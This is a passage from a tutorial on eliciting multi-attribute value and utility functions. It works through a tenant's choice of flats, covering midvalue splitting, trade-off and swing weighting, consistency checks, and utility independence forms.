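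Random errors partly cancel. If the errors in the answers are independent, each with a standard deviation of s points, the level reached after k answers is off by about s√k points. The analyst can keep k small by starting in the middle of the range. From 40 minutes, the same 100 euros leads to 48 and 56 in one direction and to 24 in the other, so no level is more than two answers from the start.

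This affects the choice of measuring step. With a step of 25 euros, the tenant would need fifteen answers to get from 60 minutes to 20, and the first ten would each be two minutes apart. If her answers vary by two minutes when he repeats a question, the sequence is mostly noise. A step of 400 euros, from 2,000 to 1,600, is too large. It is worth 32 points, more than the whole commuting range, so she could not answer even the first question.

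Between these extremes, halving the step halves the largest error that a sharp bend can cause between two levels, but it doubles the number of answers, which raises the accumulated random error by about 40%. Three to six steps across the range is probably about right for an interview. The measure should also be a change the tenant can picture easily, such as 100 euros of rent.

### Halving the range

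In midvalue splitting, the analyst finds the level that divides the value between the two ends of the range in half, then does the same for each half. The tenant's commuting range is worth 30 points and its midvalue is 45 minutes, which is therefore worth 15. The midvalues of the two halves are 52.5 and 35 minutes.

What makes 45 minutes "half" is a pair of trade-offs. In Kirkwood's definition, which Smith and Dyer quote, a person starting from a given level of another criterion would give up the same amount of it for either half of the improvement. For the tenant,

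(2,000, 45 min) ~ (1,812.50, 60 min)

(2,000, 20 min) ~ (1,812.50, 45 min).

She would pay 187.50 euros to cut her commute from 60 minutes to 45, and the same to cut it from 45 to 20. Smith and Dyer think it is very hard to find this midpoint in one go, because she has to find the commute and the sum of money together. The analyst can instead suggest a midpoint and ask what she would pay for each of the two reductions. If he suggests 40 minutes, she would pay 250 euros for the first and 125 for the second. At 50 minutes, she would pay 125 and 250. At 45 the amounts match, so it has taken six answers to find one point on the curve.

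Both comparisons must start from the same rent. Suppose the analyst starts at 1,800 euros. For the first half, she again asks for a reduction of 187.50 euros, which brings the rent to 1,612.50. If he starts the second half from there, most of the reduction falls below 1,600, where a euro is worth less to her, so she asks for about 479 euros. He would then wrongly reject 45 minutes as the midvalue. Any starting rent works if he uses it for both halves. From 1,700, she asks for about 333 euros for each half, and the midvalue is still 45 minutes.

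A mistake does less damage here than in a standard sequence, because the ends of the range are fixed. Suppose she gives 47 minutes as the first midvalue, so the analyst records it as 15 points when its true value is 13. If she then finds the midvalue of each half correctly, she names 53.5 and 37 minutes, and the analyst records each of them 1 point too high.

As a check, the first midvalue should also lie halfway in value between the two quarter points. Here the true halfway level between 53.5 and 37 minutes is 46, but she gave 47. Few people would notice a one-minute difference, so passing the check is weak evidence that the first answer was right.

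Some value functions can be determined from far fewer points. *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions* (Kirkwood and Sarin, 1980) gives conditions under which the function must follow a simple formula, and a way to test them. For instance, if moving both ends of any interval by ten minutes also moves its midvalue by ten minutes, the marginal value function must be linear or exponential, and a single midvalue fixes its shape. The tenant's answers don't meet this condition. Her midvalue between 60 and 40 minutes is 50, so her midvalue between 50 and 30 would have to be 40, but it is 42.5.

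### Asking for half the improvement

In practice, analysts rarely mention the second criterion. They ask what commute time would bring half the improvement of going from 60 minutes to 20. Smith and Dyer point out that Kirkwood's textbook defines the midvalue by trade-offs but does not mention the other criterion again when it discusses the technique. They know of only one application of the trade-off version, by Roche, and doubt whether even his subjects thought about trade-offs.

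Like a rating, the answer to this direct question expresses strength of preference, and it may or may not be the midvalue that an additive function needs. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, worked out a theory of value functions that represent such differences. Smith and Dyer take from it a set of conditions under which the two kinds of question agree:

- The criteria are mutually preferentially independent.
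- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then going from z to x is a bigger improvement than going from z to y.
- For at least one criterion, an improvement on it feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. The name for this is difference independence.

The second condition is hard to dispute. Difference independence is the one that fails, and it can fail without changing any choice. Suppose the tenant's sense of how good a flat is grows with the square of its total in the table. She still ranks all flats the same way, because squaring keeps the totals in order. In a flat of 40 square metres for 2,000 euros, shortening the commute from 60 minutes to 20 raises the total from 0 to 30 and its square from 0 to 900. She feels half of that improvement when the square reaches 450, which corresponds to a total of 21.2 and a commute of 37.6 minutes. In a flat of 80 square metres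 for 1,000 euros, the same change raises the square from 4,900 to 10,000, and she feels half of the improvement at 43.7 minutes. Her trade-offs against rent put the halfway point at 45 minutes in both flats.

The analyst can test difference independence by asking the decision maker for the halfway commute twice, once in the worst flat and once in the best. If her answers differ by more than her usual inconsistency, he should not build an additive function from direct answers. In Smith and Dyer's example of health and length of life, direct answers failed because an improvement in health is worth more to someone who will live longer.

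The direct answers can still be useful after a failure of this kind. Sometimes the size of an improvement depends on the levels of the other criteria, but the order of improvements from smallest to largest does not. If the criteria are also mutually preferentially independent, a function that represents strength of preference is either a sum or a product. If it is a product, the analyst can take logarithms to get a sum that ranks options correctly.

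Smith, who was sceptical of strength of preference, proposed to Dyer using money instead. The analyst would find out how much the person would pay for each improvement and add up the amounts. This works if the amounts do not depend on how much money the person starts with, but Dyer replied that this assumption is the same as difference independence. The assumption also forces value to be linear in money. The method fails for the tenant because the amount she would pay for the same twenty minutes doubled when the closer flat became cheaper.

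Dyer reports that people are quite willing to compare improvements, and popular software for building value functions assumes that they can, so it is reasonable to use the direct question for a first guess. The analyst can then test the guess with two matches against rent, which takes much less effort than searching for the midvalue by trade-offs from the start. The tenant should name the first guess herself. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes a version in which the analyst proposes a level and adjusts it until she agrees, and reports an experiment in which the proposed level affected participants' final answers.

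### Five answers when the break points are known

If the analyst knows that value changes slope only at 1,600 euros, 40 minutes and 60 square metres, he needs only six slopes, not whole curves. He can choose one of them freely because the unit of value is arbitrary. Auriau and colleagues set the first slope to 1 and work outwards from it, one interval at a time. Their procedure is for two people answering at once, but the idea is simpler with one.

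The value of a euro saved is r₁ above 1,600 and r₂ below it, the value of a minute saved is c₁ above 40 and c₂ below it, and the value of a square metre gained is a₁ below 60 and a₂ above it. Five matching questions are enough, and fewer would not be. The two flats in each pair are equal on the criterion that isn't listed.

| Answer | Equation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| (2,000, 40 min) ~ (1,750, 60 min) | 20·c₁ = 250·r₁ | c₁ = 12.5·r₁ |
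| (2,000, 20 min) ~ (1,875, 40 min) | 20·c₂ = 125·r₁ | c₂ = 6.25·r₁ |
| (2,000, 60 m²) ~ (1,850, 40 m²) | 20·a₁ = 150·r₁ | a₁ = 7.5·r₁ |
| (2,000, 80 m²) ~ (1,900, 60 m²) | 20·a₂ = 100·r₁ | a₂ = 5·r₁ |
| (1,600, 42 min) ~ (1,000, 60 min) | 600·r₂ = 18·c₁ | r₂ = 0.375·r₁ |

In the first four questions the tenant names a rent. In the fifth she names the commute, because no rent in the range would make a flat 60 minutes away as good as one 40 minutes away for 1,600 euros. The extra twenty minutes lose 20 points, while lowering the rent across the whole range, from 1,600 to 1,000 euros, gains only 18. So the analyst fixes both rents and leaves the commute blank. Auriau and colleagues make the same switch when an answer falls outside the pair of intervals they are studying.

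If r₁ is set to 1, going from the worst rent to the best is worth 400 + 600 × 0.375 = 625. Commuting is worth 20 × 12.5 + 20 × 6.25 = 375, and floor area is worth 20 × 7.5 + 20 × 5 = 250. The total is 1,250. To make the best flat score 100, the analyst divides everything by 12.5, which gives r₁ = 0.08, r₂ = 0.03, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5, a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4. These are the values in the original table, with no interpolation error.

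An error in one answer still affects later estimates, but fewer of them. If the tenant's first answer is 1,725 instead of 1,750, c₁ comes out as 1.1 on the scale where r₁ is 0.08. Commutes of 40 and 20 minutes then both score 2 points too high. The error also affects rent through the fifth equation, so 1,000 euros gets 51.8 points instead of 50. Floor area is unaffected because the analyst measured it directly against rents above 1,600. He should therefore measure as many slopes as he can against one interval that the tenant finds easy to think about, and use a second link only where he has to.

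### Finding the break points

This method can go wrong if the analyst chooses the wrong break points. Suppose he thinks the commuting function bends at 50 minutes. The tenant's answers correctly give 50 minutes 10 points and 20 minutes 30 points. The analyst draws a straight line between them and gives 40 minutes 16.7 points instead of 20. That error is more than twice the error of the standard sequence, and he cannot detect it from his five equations.

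Two answers are enough to test whether value is linear over an interval. If it is linear between 60 and 40 minutes, the tenant should pay the same to go from 60 to 50 minutes as from 50 to 40, starting from 2,000 euros each time. She does, at 125 euros each. Over the mistaken interval from 50 to 20 minutes, she would pay about 156 euros to go from 50 to 35 and 94 to go from 35 to 20, so the analyst would know that he had missed a bend in the value function.

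Sometimes the facts suggest where to look. A rent allowance may stop at a certain rent, or a commute may get a second change of trains beyond a certain distance. Otherwise the analyst can start with a coarse standard sequence. The levels 60, 52, 44 and 32 show that the slope changes somewhere after 52 minutes, and most simply between 44 and 32. One more question, with half the rent step, gives him the slope beyond the bend:

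(1,950, 32 min) ~ (2,000, 24 min).

The rent sequence moved in equal steps of 100 euros from 2,000 down to 1,600, so he can take 50 euros to be worth half a step, or 4 points. Eight minutes for 4 points is half a point a minute. If there is a single bend at b minutes, with a slope of 1 before it and 0.5 after it, the 8 points between 44 and 32 minutes must satisfy

(44 − b) + 0.5·(b − 32) = 8,

so b is 40. The standard sequence has found the break point and the slopes can be exact.

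A real person's value function rarely consists of two straight pieces. Bouyssou and Pirlot treat the pieces as an approximation that the analyst can improve by adding intervals, each of which adds an unknown slope. For a smooth curve, the analyst might start with a break point at the midvalue and add another only where the two-answer test fails by an amount that could change the decision.

### Criteria with only a few levels

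A standard sequence requires a continuous scale on the criterion it divides, because the tenant must be able to answer 52 or 44. Midvalue splitting also requires one, since there is no level halfway between having a balcony and not having one. But when the tenant fills in the rent, as in the first four of the five questions, the analyst chooses the levels of the other criterion, so that criterion can have very few levels.

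If a tenant is indifferent between a flat with a balcony for 2,000 euros and the same flat without one for 1,900, the balcony is worth as much as the 100-euro difference in rent, which is 8 points. A criterion with k levels takes k − 1 such questions, one for each level above the worst. The analyst should not draw a line between the levels, because the criterion has no levels in between.

In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant looking for an office grades each one's services as A, B or C, with C meaning no facilities. For an office that costs 1,500 dollars a month, he would pay 250 more to go from C to B. For one that costs 1,900, he would want 100 off to go from A down to B. Adding these amounts gives C, B and A the values 0, 250 and 350, which are correct only if a dollar is worth the same to him throughout the range from 1,500 to 1,900. Otherwise the analyst has to ask both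 questions from the same rent or convert the dollars into points first.

A criterion with two levels can also serve as the measure for a continuous one. If the balcony is worth 8 points, the tenant will match a flat 60 minutes away with a balcony to one 52 minutes away without, then continue to 44 and 32 minutes, as she did when the measure was 100 euros of rent. If the steps turn out too coarse, the analyst can use a smaller rent difference but can't divide the balcony, so rent is the better measure when he has both. If every criterion has only a few levels, he has to use choices and linear programming instead.

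## Finding the weights from trade-offs between criteria

The five matching questions gave the analyst every slope in one common unit, so they settled the weights as well. Midvalue splitting doesn't. It leaves him with three separate curves, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best:

| Criterion | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (euros a month) | 2,000 = 0 | 1,600 = 0.64 | 1,000 = 1 |
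| Commute (minutes) | 60 = 0 | 40 = 0.67 | 20 = 1 |
| Floor area (square metres) | 40 = 0 | 60 = 0.6 | 80 = 1 |

He can't tell from these curves whether the whole commuting range is worth a tenth as much as the whole rent range or just as much, so he also needs the weights.

### Two answers and a sum

Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off procedure finds the weights in three stages, which Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022), in *Best-worst Tradeoff method*, summarise. The first is to rank the ranges. The analyst describes three imaginary flats, each at its best on one criterion and at its worst on the other two:

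- 1,000 euros, 60 minutes, 40 square metres
- 2,000 euros, 20 minutes, 40 square metres
- 2,000 euros, 60 minutes, 80 square metres

The tenant prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. Rent therefore has the largest weight over these ranges and floor area the smallest.

Next, the analyst chooses a reference criterion, normally the one with the largest weight, and matches the full range of each other criterion against part of it. With n criteria this takes n − 1 matching questions. For the flats there are two, and the tenant fills in the rents on the right:

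(2,000, 20 min) ~ (1,625, 60 min)

(2,000, 80 m²) ~ (1,750, 40 m²)

On the rent curve, 1,625 euros has the value 0.6 and 1,750 euros has 0.4. The answers therefore mean

w_commute = 0.6·w_rent and w_area = 0.4·w_rent.

The last stage is to add the condition that the weights sum to 1. Since 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2, the weight of rent is 0.5, and the others are 0.3 and 0.2. In general, if xₖ is the level of the reference criterion B that matches the full range of criterion k, then

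w_B = 1 / (1 + Σ v_B(xₖ)) and wₖ = w_B·v_B(xₖ).

If the reference criterion has a lower weight, its range may be too small to compensate for a change on another criterion. For example, if the analyst had chosen commuting as the reference, no commute in the range would have made up for the move from 1,000 to 2,000 euros.

Each criterion outside the comparison can be set to any level, as long as it is the same for both flats. Liang and colleagues use the worst levels, and cite evidence that extreme options may make people's answers more consistent. But few tenants would view a flat that is cramped, remote and expensive, and they may find it easier to think about a flat of 60 square metres.

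With the weights in hand, the analyst can score three flats that are actually on the market:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1,300 euros, 50 min, 80 m²) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Q (1,000 euros, 60 min, 60 m²) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| R (1,750 euros, 30 min, 60 m²) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

On the scale from 0 to 100 these are 71, 62 and 57 points. P has the highest score by a comfortable margin, and its rent could rise by 300 euros before the tenant would be just as happy with Q.

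### Why the curves come first

Suppose the analyst skips the rent curve and draws a straight line from 2,000 to 1,000 euros. The tenant's answers are the same, but the analyst now assigns a value of 0.375 to a rent of 1,625 euros and 0.25 to a rent of 1,750. The sum becomes 1 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1.625, and the weights are 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154. With these weights and the straight line, Q scores 0.71, P 0.66 and R 0.44, so the analyst recommends Q, which is the wrong flat.

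Two errors combine here. The straight line assigns the drop from 1,300 to 1,000 euros 30% of the value of the rent range instead of 18%, and the inflated weight multiplies this exaggeration. Either error alone would have cut P's lead from 0.09 to about 0.03 but left P in first place.

The weight calculation used only the rent curve, because the other two criteria appeared only at the ends of their ranges. An analyst with little time should therefore spend it on the curve of the reference criterion. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes a compromise of this sort, in which the analyst elicits midvalues only for the most important criteria in each branch of the problem, and recommends combining it with a thorough sensitivity analysis.

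The analyst can ask the trade-off questions before the tenant splits the ranges, as Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) did with their participants in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. This order works because the tenant can name 1,625 euros without knowing what it is worth on a curve. The analyst needs the curve only when he turns her answer into a ratio of weights.

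### When the range changes

If the tenant decides not to consider rents below 1,600 euros, the rent range shrinks to 2,000–1,600 euros. The value of the rent range falls from 50 points to 32, while commuting stays at 30 and floor area at 20. Dividing each by the new total of 82 gives weights of 0.39 for rent, 0.37 for commuting and 0.24 for floor area.

She doesn't have to answer any questions again. The analyst multiplies the old weight by the share of value that the new range keeps, 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, and rescales the three numbers to sum to 1. Using the share of euros that the range keeps, 0.4, would wrongly give rent a weight of 0.29, lower than that of commuting.

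Keeping the old weights can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose one flat costs 1,600 euros and is 60 minutes away, and another of the same size costs 1,900 euros and is 20 minutes away. Leaving out floor area, they score 32 and 38 points, so the tenant prefers the second. If the analyst stretches the rent curve to run from 0 to 1 over the shorter range but leaves the weights at 0.5 and 0.3, the first flat scores 0.50 and the second 0.43.

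Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, warns that scales fitted to the options at hand tend to exaggerate small differences between them. The analyst can avoid this by setting the ranges a little wider than the current options need. Narrowing a range later takes only arithmetic, but if the rent range stops at 2,000 euros and a flat for 2,200 turns up, the analyst must ask the tenant more questions to extend the curve.

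### One question too many

Two answers always produce three weights, even if the tenant answered carelessly. To catch a mistake, the analyst has to ask another question whose answer he could already calculate from the first two. Keeney and Raiffa wrote that "it may be desirable to ask additional questions" for this reason. Huang and Brunelli (2026) write in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation* that additional questions make the weights more stable and let the analyst estimate how consistent the judgments are.

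For the flats, the spare comparison is floor area against commuting. If both flats have the same rent, what commute would make a flat of 40 square metres as good as one of 80 square metres with a 60-minute commute? With weights of 0.2 for floor area and 0.3 for commuting, the answer should be a commute with a value of two thirds, which is 40 minutes.

Suppose she says 45. That commute has a value of 0.5, so the analyst now has three equations for two ratios:

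w_commute = 0.6·w_rent

w_area = 0.4·w_rent

w_area = 0.5·w_commute

They can't all hold. He can work out how far each answer would have to move if the other two were right:

| Answer at fault | She said | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area against commute | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Floor area against rent | 1,750 euros | 1,812.50 euros |
| Commute against rent | 1,625 euros | about 1,333 euros |

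An error of nearly 300 euros is hard to believe, so one of her first two answers is more likely to be wrong. But all her answers may be right and the commuting curve wrong. The three equations would agree if 45 minutes had a value of two thirds. A failure of preferential independence could also cause the mismatch.

The analyst can only find out which of these it is by asking her again, and it helps to express both answers in euros. She would pay 187.50 euros to cut her commute from 60 minutes to 45. Her answer of 45 minutes therefore implies that the extra forty square metres are worth 187.50 euros to her, but she valued them at 250 when the analyst asked about rent directly. He asks her which amount looks right. If she says 250, he corrects the 45 to 40 and keeps the weights.

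The alternative is to keep all three answers and find the weights that fit them best. A least-squares fit minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the two sides of the equations; linear programming can minimize the largest gap instead. Here both methods give weights of 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18 to two decimals. Those weights correspond to answers of 1,600 euros, 1,775 euros and 43 minutes, so the fit has changed each answer slightly to make the three consistent.

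That is sensible if the mismatch is noise. If the 45 was a slip, the fit departs from two good answers to accommodate a bad one. Minimising the sum of the gaps, also a linear programme, avoids this by reproducing two answers exactly and putting the whole mismatch on the third. Here it puts the mismatch on the 45 and returns weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the total gap is 0.050 with the mismatch on that answer and 0.053 with it on the answer about floor area and rent, so with only three answers the choice between them is almost arbitrary.

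Before doing any of this, the analyst should check whether the conflict matters. P ranks first whichever answer he treats as wrong, and with the fitted weights it scores 0.70 to Q's 0.61, so the five-minute mismatch isn't worth another round of questions unless he also needs the weights for other flats.

### A star or a chain

The trade-off procedure compares each of the other criteria with the reference criterion, so the comparisons form a star. The analyst could instead compare neighbours in the ranking, such as rent with commuting and then commuting with floor area, which makes a chain. Both take n − 1 questions, but errors can build up more in a chain. Suppose each answer gives a ratio of weights with an independent proportional error of s. In a star, the ratio of any two weights depends on at most two answers, so its error is at most about 1.4s. In a chain of ten criteria, the ratio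 of the first weight to the last depends on nine answers, so its error is about 3s.

A star gives a poor estimate of a very light criterion's weight. Suppose a cellar is worth 2 points to the tenant, or 25 euros of rent. If she thinks about rent in steps of 50 euros, she will answer either 0 or 50, and the cellar's weight will either drop to zero or double. If she compares the cellar with floor area instead, she can answer "3 square metres", which is only 10% off. It seems best to compare the heavy criteria directly with rent, and each light one with a criterion closer to its own weight.

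In a star, every weight also depends on the rent curve, so a mistake in that curve distorts all the weights together, as the straight-line example showed. A spare question that again involves rent may not reveal the mistake. Comparing floor area with commuting is a better check because it doesn't involve rent.

The choice of reference criterion can change people's answers. Sun and colleagues had 336 people in six European countries compare apartments on rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. The middle criterion's weight averaged 0.27 when calculated from comparisons with each person's heaviest criterion, and 0.33 when calculated from comparisons with the lightest. The researchers attribute the gap to anchoring, where people start from the worst level and adjust too little.

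With dozens of criteria, neither a star nor a chain is practical, so analysts usually sort the criteria into groups, weight them within each group, then weight the groups. Weighting the groups is the weak step. A tenant can say what a shorter commute is worth in rent, but "location" and "comfort" have no worst-to-best ranges to trade against each other. Huang and Brunelli propose skipping comparisons between groups. The decision maker compares criteria within each group, then compares a few of them across groups, typically those with the highest and lowest weights in each, so that every judgment is about criteria with measurable levels.

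### Swings, prices and two references

Several other procedures can be used to find the weights of the same additive function. They differ in the form of the question and in the assumptions that must hold for the answers to give the correct weights.

| Method | Question to the decision maker | Judgments for n criteria | Tenant's answers | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off procedure | What level of the heaviest criterion makes these options equal? | n − 1 | 1,625 and 1,750 euros | The curve of the heaviest criterion is right |
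| Swing weighting | If the biggest improvement counts as 100, what does this one count as? | n − 1 | 60 and 40 | Felt size of improvement agrees with trade-offs |
| Pricing out | How much money is this improvement worth? | n − 1 | 375 and 250 euros | Money has constant value |
| Best-worst trade-off | The trade-off question, against both the heaviest and the lightest criterion | 2n − 3 | 1,625 euros, 1,750 euros and 40 minutes | All curves but the lightest criterion's are right |

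The counts leave out the initial ranking, and the time it takes to find the curves.

In swing weighting, the tenant imagines the worst possible flat and says which criterion she would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. If she rates them 60 and 40, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The analyst needs no value curve for this, so the method is quick and an error in the rent curve cannot affect the weights.

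It has the same weakness as direct midvalue questions. Suppose again that her sense of how good a flat is grows with the square of its total. Starting from the worst flat, improving rent alone across its full range raises the square from 0 to 2,500, while doing the same for commuting raises it to 900 and for floor area to 400. She would honestly rate the swings 100, 36 and 16, giving weights of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. P and Q would then score almost the same, about 0.72, even though her choices between flats have not changed.

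Liang and colleagues also object that swing weighting has no consistency check. An analyst could add one by asking her to rate the floor-area swing directly against the commuting swing. A harder problem is that the imagined options can be absurd. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to deal with an invasive species, rejects plain swing weighting because an expert would have had to judge outcomes in which every criterion but one was at its worst level. In the trade-off procedure, the analyst can avoid this by choosing ordinary levels for the criteria on which the two options are the same.

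In pricing out, the tenant puts a sum of money on each improvement. It is one of four methods that 200 people used to weight criteria for nuclear waste sites in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Starting from a rent of 2,000 euros, the tenant values the full commuting range at 375 euros and the full floor-area range at 250. If the analyst compares these sums with the 1,000 euros of the rent range, he gets weights of 0.615 for rent, 0.231 for commuting and 0.154 for floor area. These are the same wrong weights as with the straight line, because he has again assumed that every euro of rent matters equally across the range.

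The amount the tenant would pay for an improvement depends on the rent she starts from, so asking again from the other end of the rent range exposes the problem. Starting from 1,000 euros, the same two improvements are worth 750 and 625 euros to her, and the weight of rent falls to 0.42. When the two sets of prices differ this much, the analyst should go back and elicit the value function for rent.

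Money works better for pricing whole options. The analyst asks the tenant what rent would make a flat of 60 square metres, 40 minutes from work, exactly as good as P, and repeats this for Q and R. The answers are about 1,367, 1,625 and 1,687.50 euros. The flat with the lowest equivalent rent is the best, whether or not a euro is always worth the same, and the analyst needs neither weights nor curves to find it. But each new flat requires a new answer, and the tenant has to weigh up to three changes at once unless he splits the comparison into steps.

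The best-worst trade-off method of Liang and colleagues asks more questions than the weights require. The analyst matches every criterion against the heaviest, then every criterion against the lightest. The two sets share the comparison between heaviest and lightest, so n criteria take 2n − 3 questions. For the flats, these are the two trade-off questions and the spare one about floor area and commuting. Six criteria take nine questions, while comparing every pair would take fifteen. The analyst then fits the weights by linear programming. In the older best-worst method, people instead rate importance from 1 to 9 and don't have to consider the ranges.

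They tried it on a choice between seven European ports, made by a program manager at the storage company Vopak. She gave the most weight to handling charges and the least to customs service. Her nine answers conflicted. Her comparisons with handling charges implied that a port's reputation mattered more than its security fee, while her comparisons with customs service implied the reverse. When the researchers showed her the conflicts, she revised three of the comparisons with customs service, after which all the answers agreed on the order of the criteria. Rotterdam ranked first among the seven ports.

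Her answers agreed on the order of the weights but not on their sizes. She had first matched the full range of customs service to an improvement in reputation from 3.8 to 5.2, on a scale that ended at 6.06. Her comparisons with handling charges implied a level of about 4.5 instead of 5.2, but she overshot by changing her answer to 4.2. This raised the weight of reputation from 1.9 to 7.7 times that of customs service, when her other answers implied 3.4 times.

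Such jumps are likely with the lightest criterion, because its whole range is worth only a small part of the range of any heavier criterion, so a small change in the answer makes a large change in the ratio of their weights. An analyst with time for a few extra questions may do better to use them to compare the heavy criteria with each other, since errors in those weights are the most likely to change which option ranks first.

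## Extending the model to uncertain outcomes

The analyst can now rank any flats whose rent, commute and floor area the tenant knows in advance, but often the tenant won't know them. Suppose she can get flat R, which scores 57 points, by signing today. If she gives up R to bid for P, which scores 71, she has an 80% chance of getting P. Otherwise she ends up with a 40-square-metre flat that is 50 minutes from work, rents for 2,000 euros and scores 10.

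The tenant's answers so far don't determine which numbers the analyst should average to compare bidding with R. The points come from questions about sure flats, and as Smith and Dyer note, any increasing transformation of a value function keeps the order of sure options. If the analyst averages the point totals, bidding gets 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 10 = 58.8, slightly more than R. If he averages their square roots, R comes out ahead, by 7.55 to 7.37.

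In 1972, Woodward-Clyde's planning committee scored the firm's objectives with an additive value function. One of the shortcomings Keeney lists is that the function was unsuitable for policies with uncertain consequences.

### What a utility function adds

A utility function gives each option a number so that the decision maker prefers the gamble with the higher average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, explains how to obtain these numbers. The decision maker compares getting a flat for certain with a gamble that has a chance p of the best flat and 1 − p of the worst. The flat's utility is the p at which she finds the two equally good. If she is willing to replace every flat in a gamble with its equivalent chance of the best one, each gamble reduces to a single chance of the best flat against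 the worst, and she should choose the gamble with the larger chance.

Some choices don't need this. If the fallback flat scored 60 points instead of 10, bidding would beat R whatever the outcome. When there are few possible outcomes, the analyst can ask for each p directly. When rents and commutes vary continuously, there are too many outcomes to ask about, so he again looks for independence conditions that break the task into parts.

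### Gambles on one criterion at a time

A criterion is utility independent of the others if the decision maker's preferences over gambles on it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. To test this for rent, the analyst describes a flat of 40 square metres, 60 minutes from work, with a rent of either 1,000 or 2,000 euros depending on a coin toss. He asks the tenant what guaranteed rent would be exactly as good as the gamble, and she says 1,720. She gives the same answer for a flat of 80 square metres, 20 minutes from work, so rent passes the test.

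Keeney points out that utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure option is a gamble with only one outcome. The reverse does not hold. A second tenant could make the same choices between sure flats as the first, but have a utility equal to the square root of the total points. To avoid a given gamble on rent, she would accept a guaranteed rent of 1,844 euros in the worst flat but only 1,714 in the best. She is more cautious about rent when the rest of the flat is bad, which no question about sure flats would have revealed.

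With two criteria x and y that are utility independent of each other, only one formula is possible. The proof in Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, is short. Give the worst levels, x₀ and y₀, a utility of 0 together. Fixing y at a different level can only stretch and shift the utility function for x, and the same goes for y when x is fixed:

u(x, y) = u(x₀, y) + b(y)·u(x, y₀)

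u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + d(x)·u(x₀, y)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[b(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [d(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

The left side can change only with y and the right side only with x, so both equal some constant k. Putting b(y) = 1 + k·u(x₀, y) back into the first line gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y).

This also simplifies gambles in which chance settles the two criteria independently, because the analyst can replace each uncertain criterion with its sure equivalent. For a coin flip between commutes of 20 and 60 minutes, the tenant's sure equivalent is about 46 minutes. If one coin flip decides her rent and another decides her commute, the gamble is as good to her as a guaranteed flat that costs 1,720 euros and is about 46 minutes away.

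### Two coin flips

Additive independence is stronger. It requires that the decision maker care only about the probabilities on each criterion separately, not about which levels occur together. *2534 Lecture 3* (Boutilier, 2011) gives two gambles that both have a 60% chance of the good level on one criterion and a 30% chance of the good level on another. In one, the second good level never occurs without the first, and in the other, it occurs without the first 12% of the time. Under additive independence, the two gambles are equally good.

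The usual test is simpler. Keeping floor area the same throughout, the analyst offers the tenant a choice of two coin flips:

- 1,000 euros and 20 minutes, or 2,000 euros and 60 minutes
- 1,000 euros and 60 minutes, or 2,000 euros and 20 minutes

Each rent and each commute has an even chance in both flips, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent. Someone who dislikes risk over the two criteria together will choose the mixed flip, because it guarantees one good feature, while the other flip could leave her with a flat that is both expensive and remote. Someone who cares little about a low rent unless the commute is also short will choose the all-or-nothing flip.

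In Keeney's formula, the average utility of the all-or-nothing flip exceeds that of the mixed one by half of k times the product of the utilities of the two mixed outcomes. A preference for the mixed flip therefore means that k is negative, and indifference means that it is zero. One comparison is enough only because the criteria have already passed the test of utility independence, which makes k the same everywhere. Otherwise the tenant would have to be indifferent at every pair of rents and every pair of commutes. If she is, then

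u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

for all levels, which makes u a sum of one part for x and one for y.

### The additive, multiplicative and multilinear forms

For n criteria, let uᵢ be the utility function on criterion i, scaled from 0 to 1, and let kᵢ be the utility of an option that is at its best on that criterion and at its worst on all the others. The additive form is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

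and the multiplicative form is

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

The multilinear form adds a separate constant for every combination of criteria. With three criteria it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

| Form | What must hold | Scaling constants | For the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive independence | n, which sum to 1 | 3 |
| Multiplicative | Every set of criteria is utility independent of the rest | n, and K, which follows from them | 3 and K |
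| Multilinear | Each single criterion is utility independent of the rest | 2ⁿ − 1, which sum to 1 | 7 |

In the multiplicative form, K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁) … (1 + Kkₙ), because the best option has a utility of 1. If the kᵢ sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the decision maker prefers mixed flips. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive, and if they sum to exactly 1, K is zero and the form is additive.

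Keeney's 1971 paper shows that the analyst needs the utility of every combination of best and worst levels to use the multilinear form. The flats have eight such combinations. Two of them have utilities of 0 and 1 by definition, so the analyst has to ask six gamble questions. Some of these involve unusual flats, such as one with 80 square metres for 1,000 euros, an hour from work.

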